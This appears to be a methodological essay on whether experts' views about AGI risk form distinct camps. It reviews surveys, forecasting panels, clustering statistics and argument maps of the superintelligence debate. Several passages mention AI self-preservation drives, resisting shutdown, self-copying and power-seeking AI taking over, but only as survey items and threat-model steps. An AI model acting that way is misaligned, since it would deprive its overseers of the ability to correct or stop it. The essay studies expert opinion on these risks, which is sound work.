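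Some disagreements are also worse than others, but unweighted kappa counts them all equally. If a second reader used Chalmers's four stances in the same proportions as he did but disagreed with him about five of the 25 replies, kappa would be 0.71, whether the reader had confused "convinced" with "sympathetic" or with "wholly sceptical". For ordered categories like these, researchers often use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

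Chalmers, O'Neil, Prunkl and Whittlestone, Amadori and colleagues, Sarma and colleagues, and Morris report no test of this kind. The omission hardly matters for Chalmers, who was introducing a list of replies that anyone can check. It also matters little for O'Neil, who disclaimed scientific method, or for Prunkl and Whittlestone, who were proposing questions for researchers to ask themselves. It matters more for the three doctrines, which their authors present as categories that experts' views naturally fall into. If that is true, two people who have read only the definitions should be able to find the same categories in the same texts. The omission also matters for *VET*, because Morris wants ordinary readers to apply the framework to the news.

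The test would require written rules for cases so far left to judgement, such as an essay that describes a wonderful future and mentions a serious risk of extinction. It would also require more than 30 essays. At a kappa of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9 with 30 essays and from roughly 0.63 to 0.77 with 300.

A high score would show only that readers can apply the rules consistently. Two people who sorted authors by the first letter of their surnames would get a kappa of 1, but their groups wouldn't help anyone understand the dispute. A low score would be more informative. If readers who know the definitions can't agree on who belongs to the replacement doctrine, then a statement such as "most economists hold the replacement doctrine" has no definite meaning.

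## Looking for groups in survey answers

To find out whether experts' opinions fall into groups, researchers have to ask many people the same questions and look for patterns in the answers. Classifying essays isn't enough, because two readers might agree perfectly about which essays belong to which doctrine even if experts' opinions vary gradually from one doctrine to the next.

Suppose that 1,000 people rate their worry about AGI from 0 to 100. If most answers are near 20 or near 80, with few in between, there are two groups, and a researcher could find them without having any labels in mind. If most answers are near 50, with fewer towards both ends, the researcher can still call everyone above 50 "worried", but a cutoff of 45 or 60 would be just as reasonable. Real groups should also reappear when someone changes the questions or draws a new sample. Membership should also predict something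 not used to form the groups, such as the answer to a question that the researcher held back.

### Field's two worldviews

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for patterns of belief among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

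The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants said how well they knew various technical terms and how soon they wanted AGI. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once before and once after reading a short text. The table gives the mean ratings from before participants read the text.

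| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.34 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.54 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
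| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |

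The safety researchers differ sharply from everyone else on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated, but hardly at all on self-preservation. All nine means in their column are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven respondents. The industry means are consistent with 14 respondents.

Field then calculated how strongly the answers to different statements correlate, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. A diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and p is below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would produce a correlation that large less than one time in 20. The diagram includes only the five statements with the strongest correlations, along with how soon people wanted AGI.

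Field concluded from these correlations that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints". Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" think future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know less AI safety terminology. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

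These beliefs fit together because a tool without goals has no reason to resist being turned off. But Field reports correlations between beliefs, not a cluster analysis of people, and many people mix the two viewpoints. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements, although Field assigns them to opposite worldviews. Someone can, without contradiction, take a risk seriously and think that other people exaggerate it.

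### One scale that looks like two camps

We can test Field's inference by imagining a population that has no groups at all. Each person has some level of concern about AI, c, and these levels follow a single bell curve. The answer to an "agent" statement depends partly on c and partly on e, which covers everything peculiar to that person and statement:

x = 0.6c + 0.8e

The variables c and e are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The number 0.6 is called the loading. "Tool" statements have a loading of −0.6 because concerned people tend to reject them.

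Two agent statements share only c, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two tool statements also correlate at (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36, and a tool statement correlates with an agent statement at −0.36. Only 87 of Field's participants reached the last third of the survey. In a sample of that size, a true correlation of 0.36 will be measured as 0.25 or more about 87% of the time, or somewhat less often when people have to round their answers to a five-point scale. A diagram of this population would therefore show two bundles of beliefs, with positive correlations within each and negative ones between them, even though no camps exist.

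Now imagine a population that really does consist of two equally large groups, with no correlation between statements inside either group. Suppose that the group averages differ by 1.5 standard deviations on every statement, using the standard deviation within a group. The correlation between two statements across the whole population is then

(1.5² / 4) / (1 + 1.5² / 4) = 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36

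This is exactly the correlation that the single scale produced, so no table of correlations can tell these two populations apart.

The distribution of total scores can show whether people fall along one scale or into two groups. Each person's total is the sum of their scores on the five statements in Field's diagram, with the tool statements reversed so that a high number always means concern. If there is one scale, the totals form a single hump. If there are two groups, their average totals are 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 apart, with a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.2 inside each group. That gap of about 3.4 standard deviations produces two humps with a clear dip between them. A single statement would not reveal the groups, because two equal bell curves merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Anyone with the individual answers could draw a histogram of the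 totals in a few minutes.

Recruitment can also create correlations. Suppose that answers to the statements about the off switch and overstated risks were uncorrelated among the seven safety researchers, and also among everyone else. Given the published means and standard deviations, the two statements would still correlate at about 0.13 in the sample of 86, because the safety researchers, who make up 8% of it, reject both so firmly. That is about half the correlation required for a link in the diagram.

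### What the statements could not find

Field based the nine statements on objections to AI safety raised in 42 interviews with AI experts. Vael Gates, who conducted the interviews, presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked for reactions. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections, chose the nine most common, and arranged them under headings from an earlier taxonomy by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A survey built this way is likely to show that people differ mainly in how far they accept the case for existential risk, because that is the subject of its statements.

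Some participants' written comments don't fit this scale. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about slow structural harms, such as growing inequality. None of the nine statements covers either concern. O'Neil, who worries about present algorithms but does not believe in a singularity, might therefore look like an ordinary sceptic in Field's data. Someone who expects AI to become an uncontrollable agent and welcomes that would also be hard to identify.

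Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with research on AI safety. For example, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer and is too weak to count as a link by the diagram's rule. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it and learn the term.

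In the reading experiment, participants read an excerpt from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions shifted too little to establish an effect. Field takes this resistance as support for distinct worldviews. But people in the middle of a continuous scale can be as resistant as people at either end, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of resistance.

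### Statistical tests for groups

A latent class model assumes that each person belongs to one of K hidden groups. Each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and within a group the answers to different statements are independent. The probability that someone gives a particular set of nine answers is then

P(x₁, …, x₉) = Σₖ πₖ × pₖ(x₁) × … × pₖ(x₉)

where πₖ is the share of people in group k and pₖ(x₁) is the probability that a member of group k gives the answer x₁ to the first statement. A program finds the shares and probabilities that fit the data best for one group, two groups, three groups and so on. The researcher compares these models with each other and with a model that has one continuous scale, using a measure that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

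If we reduce Field's answers to "agrees" and "doesn't agree", two groups require 19 parameters (nine probabilities for each group and one for their relative size). The continuous scale requires 18 (a loading and a threshold for each statement), so the comparison would be nearly even. With all five ratings, two groups would require 73 parameters, which is far too many for about 100 people.

Even if the groups fit better, they may be slices of a continuum. If the program finds groups with low, medium and high concern, and each differs from the next in the same direction on every statement, a scale is probably the simpler description. Better evidence for types would be one group showing more concern than another on some statements and less on others. For example, one group might expect AGI soon and trust the off switch, while another thinks AGI is far away and doesn't trust it.

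Ordinary clustering programs need even more checking, because many of them will produce two clusters whenever someone asks for two. If you cut a single bell curve in the middle, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so a large difference between clusters proves nothing. One common check, the silhouette, compares a person's average distance from members of their own cluster, a, with their average distance from members of the nearest other cluster, b:

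s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means the person fits their cluster well, and a value near 0 means they are on the border between clusters. To judge how high the values should be, researchers can simulate many surveys from a one-scale model, cluster them the same way, and check whether the real data give clearly higher values. They can also resample the respondents and check whether the same people still end up together. But stability alone is not enough, because a program may cut one long cloud of points at about the same place every time.

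### Grouping people by what they rank highest

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, is a way to look for shared viewpoints by correlating people instead of statements. Participants typically sort a few dozen statements into a fixed pattern, with a few places for "most agree", a few for "most disagree" and more in between. They can't agree strongly with everything, so they have to decide which statements matter most to them.

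Suppose three people rank four worries about AI: loss of control, misuse by criminals, unemployment and corporate power. Ana ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, Ben ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4 and Chen ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1. The rank correlation is 0.8 between Ana and Ben, −1 between Ana and Chen, and −0.8 between Ben and Chen. With more people and more statements, a researcher can extract factors, each a typical ranking that several people come close to.

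*Personal conceptions of creativity among researchers* (2025) applied the method to a contested concept and identified four viewpoints. One treats creativity as an intangible inner quality, while another stresses problem-solving and social impact. People's field of study and how much they worked on creativity research predicted which viewpoint they were closest to. *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* used the method with 43 graduate students and faculty members at a university in Qatar. Its subject was what makes researchers ready for AI, not AGI. It found five factors, one of which apparently has two opposed versions (a "5 + 1" solution), and no consensus.

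A continuum of concern about AGI would produce an opposed pair like this. The most and least concerned people would rank the statements in opposite orders, and people in the middle would match neither order well. A Q study therefore doesn't prove that people fall into separate groups. It also can't measure how common a viewpoint is, because researchers usually choose a small, varied set of participants. Its advantage over Field's design is that it can reveal several viewpoints with different priorities, if the statements cover enough of the dispute.

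The Delphi method is much less suitable for finding groups. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and receive feedback between rounds, often with the aim of reaching a consensus. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The method is useful for setting priorities, but feedback that draws experts together can hide groups that existed at the start.

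### Groups chosen in advance

Many surveys recruit people from chosen groups and then compare the groups' answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The groups gave similar median dates for a 50% chance of AI that can do most human jobs, but their average probabilities of an extremely bad outcome differed.

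| Group | Response rate | 50% chance of human-level AI | Extremely bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (the first two rows) and "technical" ones, though they also say that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work. Interest in AGI would separate the same rows equally well, as would attendance at a conference that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted.

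In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with two groups recruited because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting mainly geopolitical events). Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

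| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

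The two groups agreed almost exactly that very capable AI would arrive this century. A typology based only on whether people think AGI is possible and whether they expect it by 2100 would put nearly all of them in the same cell. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards and how quickly.

The institute considered four explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding did not seem to be the main one, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. Participants looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion) that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7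 percentage points between the median pair.

Different expectations about the longer term mattered more. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A more general difference in outlook seemed to underlie these disagreements. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many animal species died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter replied that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the group trusts such arguments on other subjects too, which the project did not test.

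The size of the gap does not show whether experts in general form two groups. Picking the 11 tallest and the 11 shortest pupils in a school would also produce two groups with a large gap between them, even though most pupils are somewhere in the middle. The institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned participants, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested others. The institute also notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

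We can't yet tell from forecasting accuracy which kind of forecaster to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall.

### A larger panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a much broader survey that the institute started in June 2025. The institute asks for monthly forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public.

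The four professions hardly differ in their forecasts. Comparing all six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons, of which only 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups can miss moderate differences. Their categories, unlike Field's, also don't separate AI safety researchers from other experts. Still, a typology that assumes economists are sceptics and AI company employees are enthusiasts would classify this panel badly.

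The experts nevertheless disagree a great deal. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to earn at least 50% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues also asked for ranges, which allowed them to separate disagreement from uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

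Across the questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within individual experts' forecasts and 51% was between experts. If we classify experts by their best guesses, we ignore about half of the variation. We can't tell from these figures whether the experts form groups, because two tight clusters and one broad spread can have the same variance.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, divided the variation in answers further by asking for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the sample as 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

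About 84% of the variation in economists' forecasts of American economic growth in 2030 came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3%. The last figure is small partly because the economists thought that even rapid progress would change growth very little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, a difference of about 13 percentage points. If rapid progress adds roughly one percentage point to growth, this difference moves their overall forecasts apart by 0.13 points.

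Economists' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are a poor predictor of how they expect it to affect growth. This supports treating economic scepticism as a separate dimension, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. But each scenario combined mental abilities with robotics, so two people who gave the same probability to "rapid progress" may have imagined different machines. The sample may also have lacked people with the most extreme views about AI progress, who might disagree with economists for different reasons.

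### Whether people stay where they are

A type is more convincing if its members still belong to it a few months later. Testing this requires a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Repeated surveys of different people can't show how many individuals changed their minds. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023, but this could reflect a change in who answered as well as changes of mind.

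In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, but the superforecasters' most common choice changed from "decade" to "century". Classifying each group by its most common choice would therefore put the superforecasters in a different category, although their average rose by only 0.39.

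The same survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the experts expected this in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. These are forecasts of other people's judgement, so they may differ from the forecasters' own views of when AGI will arrive. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because of an error about one of them, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

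On some risks, superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. If everyone accepted these two figures and disagreed only about the speed of progress, their overall forecasts would lie roughly between 2% and 10%. In the 2023 collaboration, however, median forecasts ranged from 0.12% to 20%, though for a different definition of catastrophe. Even perfectly classifying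 experts by how fast they expect AI to improve would probably leave most of that gap unexplained.

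## Mapping arguments instead of people

Experts who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree widely about the danger, so explaining their disagreement requires looking at their reasons. An argument map lays out those reasons as a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or dispute others. A person's position is the set of claims they accept or reject, so the mapmaker never has to assign anyone to a camp.

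*Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping* describes some conventions for classroom maps. Every premise gets its own box because each needs its own justification. Premises that form a reason only when combined share a coloured envelope. A premise can also be the conclusion of a further argument, so maps usually grow into trees.

### Three premises and their critics

Chalmers set out the argument for superintelligence in numbered premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is a superintelligence. The argument runs:

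1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

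Premise 1 rests on the emulation argument and on the argument that, because evolution produced intelligence once, an artificial version of evolution might produce it again. Premise 2 rests on the idea that people can extend the methods that produce AI at least a little further. Premise 3 rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. The objections of Lucas, Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and Block all concern the emulation argument, so even if they succeed, they don't affect premises 2 and 3.

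The table places the critics who replied to Chalmers in 2012 by what they attack.

| Critic | Objection | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plotnitsky | The brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce within centuries | Premise 1, both supports |
| Shulman and Bostrom | The evolution of intelligence may have been an extraordinary fluke, which only its products are around to observe | Premise 1, the argument from evolution |
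| Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn | AI will leave out understanding, embodiment or culture | Premise 1, most naturally |
| Aleksander | AI is far off, and designing something more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Bringsjord | Ordinary computers can't create machines of a higher computational class, to which humans already belong | Premise 2 or 3, and also premise 1 |
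| McDermott | Improvements will shrink towards a limit | Premise 3 |
| Prinz | We probably live in a simulation, and its creators will destroy us before we threaten them | No premise; he predicts a defeater |
| Dennett | Any measure of intelligence that people devise will be too human-centred | The measure that all the premises use |

Chalmers judged that setting out the premises was only partly successful. Of the seven critics he counted as wholly sceptical, only three (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) engaged with the arguments in detail, so the places of the other four in the table are partly guesswork.

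People who disagree about the singularity can still criticize the same argument. Shulman and Bostrom discussed the singularity sympathetically, and Plotnitsky rejected it, but all three cast doubt on the argument from evolution. Chalmers conceded enough to give that argument a secondary role. His concession does not undermine Premise 1 if the emulation argument is sound, because a premise needs only one sound argument to support it.

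McDermott's objection shows why it helps to match each supporting claim to the right premise. He argued that no method can be extended without limit, but extendible methods support only premise 2, which needs only a small extension. McDermott also pointed out that improvements that keep shrinking can add up to a finite limit. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as a gain of at least some fixed amount. This answers the mathematical point, but he admits that a critic can still ask whether steps of that size will continue.

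### The premise nobody discussed

That question is about the proportionality thesis, on which Chalmers suspected the whole argument might depend. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 replies focused on it. He also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of these, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, so if we reject it, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, we need a reason to expect machine design to be different.

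Thorstad argued directly against the thesis in 2024. He accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument, granting that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth needed to get from there to superintelligence.

Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before people had made the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

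Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research, because its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

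These are good reasons to expect returns to diminish eventually. Chalmers can accept this, because premise 3 requires growth to continue only until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. So the disagreement is about whether returns diminish before or after that point, and neither the history of transistors nor the example of Turing settles it. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if the best possible algorithms are not much better than ours, speed alone might be enough, as with a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. This argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, so it needs its own box on the map, though Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply to it too.

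### Two ways to reach 36%

Suppose Maya and Tom both put the chance of superintelligence this century at 36%, assuming no defeaters. A survey would record the same answer for both, and sorting people by conclusion would put them in the same camp. Mapping their arguments requires a probability from each of them for every step, given that the previous one has happened.

| Step | Maya | Tom | Maya's conclusion if she adopts Tom's answer here | Tom's conclusion if he adopts Maya's |
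| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There will be AI | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| If AI, then AI+ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| If AI+, then AI++ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| **All three** | **0.36** | **0.36** | | |

Maya is fairly confident of human-level AI but unsure whether an intelligence explosion would follow, so Thorstad's paper could change her mind. It would matter to Tom only if it made him less certain of that last step. He doubts whether anyone will build human-level AI at all, which is closer to Plotnitsky's worries about complexity.

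News can also move their estimates apart. If somebody builds human-level AI and nothing else changes, Maya's estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, while Tom's rises to 0.9 × 1.0 = 90%. Because they start from the same conclusion, their estimates will also diverge if one of them is persuaded to accept the other's answer at any single step.

Multiplying probabilities works only if the steps form a single chain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this method but warns that it can miss parallel paths to the same outcome. For example, in a live debate in June 2026, *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against one challenger at a time: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people won't align the first ones (make them pursue the right goals), and the outcome will be lethal even if they do.

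Suppose a challenger gives these claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The third claim describes a second way for things to go wrong if the second claim is false. If unaligned superintelligence is always fatal, the probability of disaster is therefore 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60%, rather than the 20% given by multiplying the three probabilities. Refuting only the second claim lowers it to 40%.

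### Eight hundred arguments on seven sheets

Chalmers's argument is short, with only three premises. The largest map of a related dispute is *Can Computers Think?*, published in 1998 by Robert Horn and three colleagues. Saygin (2001) writes in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates* that the map addresses the difficulty even advanced researchers have in finding arguments about AI, which span decades and are scattered across the publications of many disciplines.

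Yoshimi (2004) reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* that between 1992 and 1997 the team read more than 400 articles and books, extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors, and grouped them into 77 regions, each about a question such as whether computers can be creative. The maps fill seven sheets, each three feet by four according to *Can Computers Think?* (1999), an announcement of an event with two of the mapmakers. They cover only the claim that machines can or will be able to think, so in Chalmers's terms they mostly concern premise 1.

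The maps connect arguments with links such as "is supported by" and "is disputed by". Yoshimi later explained that the team counted a second argument as disputing a first only if its conclusion contradicted some statement in the first, it was relevant to the first, and its author intended it as an objection. To test relevance, the mapmaker turns the first claim into a question. If the claim is that computers that pass the Turing test can think, the question is whether such computers can think. Replying that computers can't think because they can't be creative doesn't answer that question.

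Most chains of relevant replies were less than five or six moves long, because people drift off the subject. But more than ten or twenty authors might attack the same claim.

Large maps are hard to read, and each of the team's attempts to fix this had a drawback. They squeezed the chains together to fit everything on seven sheets, which by Yoshimi's account largely hid the structure the maps were supposed to show. They also allowed each argument to dispute only one other, since extra arrows would have produced what Yoshimi calls "visual spaghetti". When an author attacked several claims, the team wrote a separate version of the objection for each. Yoshimi admits that these versions were in effect new arguments, so the map contains objections in forms that their authors never used.

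*Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (Horn, 1998) lists 11 criteria the team used to decide what to leave out. For example, the maps include only published arguments and exclude the most technical ones. They also exclude tentative arguments because, as Horn puts it, mapmakers rarely draw a road that "may exist". This makes mapping easier, but it is a drawback in a dispute about the future, where the most careful authors are often the most tentative. The maps do include some claims that hardly anyone had explicitly made. Many authors attacked the idea that machines can have free will, for instance, so the team added that claim to show what they were arguing against.

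### From hypotheses to probabilities

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a much smaller map for people who already work on AI safety, to show why researchers who share a general concern favour different arguments and lines of work. The accompanying text lists 15 hypotheses, all phrased as questions, such as whether today's machine-learning methods will scale to AGI and whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with goals. Arrows show how an answer to one question counts for or against other claims without strictly implying them.

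The map separates the question of whether AI capabilities will jump on the way to AGI from the question of whether they will jump afterwards. Cottier and Shah note that published work had not distinguished the two very clearly. A person can answer no to the first and yes to the second. The second question is close to premise 3 of Chalmers's argument.

They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. This keeps the diagram short, but outsiders often reject those premises, and the map has no place for their disagreement. One reader asked for added questions about when AGI will arrive and whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Another asked about a missing arrow, and Cottier replied that the connection was too weak to fit within the "clutter budget".

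A larger team then tried to turn the diagram into a quantitative model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the result, which draws on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The team used software that can combine probability estimates and place diagrams inside other diagrams, so a reader can open one box at a time. This nesting reduces clutter but usually hides most of the map.

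The project later modelled an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of steps. The steps are, in outline, that it will be possible to build such systems, that people will have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that people will deploy unsafe ones that then take over. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents the model, which has about 150 objects, and applies it to estimates from AI safety researchers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe.

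The model has blanks for a few reviewers, who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. If someone thinks a step is badly worded, any probability they give for it will misrepresent their view. Others find no particular flaw in the argument but say that long, abstract arguments of this kind often turn out to be wrong. No step in the model represents that doubt, so the modellers added separate estimates based on more general considerations and let users decide how much weight to give them. This is a sensible repair, but it may leave most of a sceptic's view in a single number that the model doesn't break down.

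Building such models takes a lot of reading. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that extracts formal probabilistic models from ordinary text. The system could save much of this work, but someone would still have to check whether two authors who use the same phrase are making the same claim.

### The 2026 map of the doom debate

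In May 2026 nine participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, released an interactive tree. In their introduction, Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, say they wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, so they tried to build it entirely from statements of probability. The top of the tree is

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(¬A) × P(E | ¬A)

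E is a feared event, such as human extinction within 30 years. A covers the worlds in which AI makes E more likely, and ¬A covers the rest. If a user thinks A is 80% likely and gives E a probability of 20% under A and 1% under ¬A, the overall probability of E is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 16.2%.

Three more questions divide the AI-driven worlds: whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several; if from one, whether that AI has an internal model of the danger it causes; and if it does, whether it expects the disaster. A second *We made a map of the doom debate* post (2026) explains that the branches at each level must exclude one another and add up to 100%, which is the usual test for a typology. The tree also avoids missing parallel paths, because it adds up the different routes to disaster.

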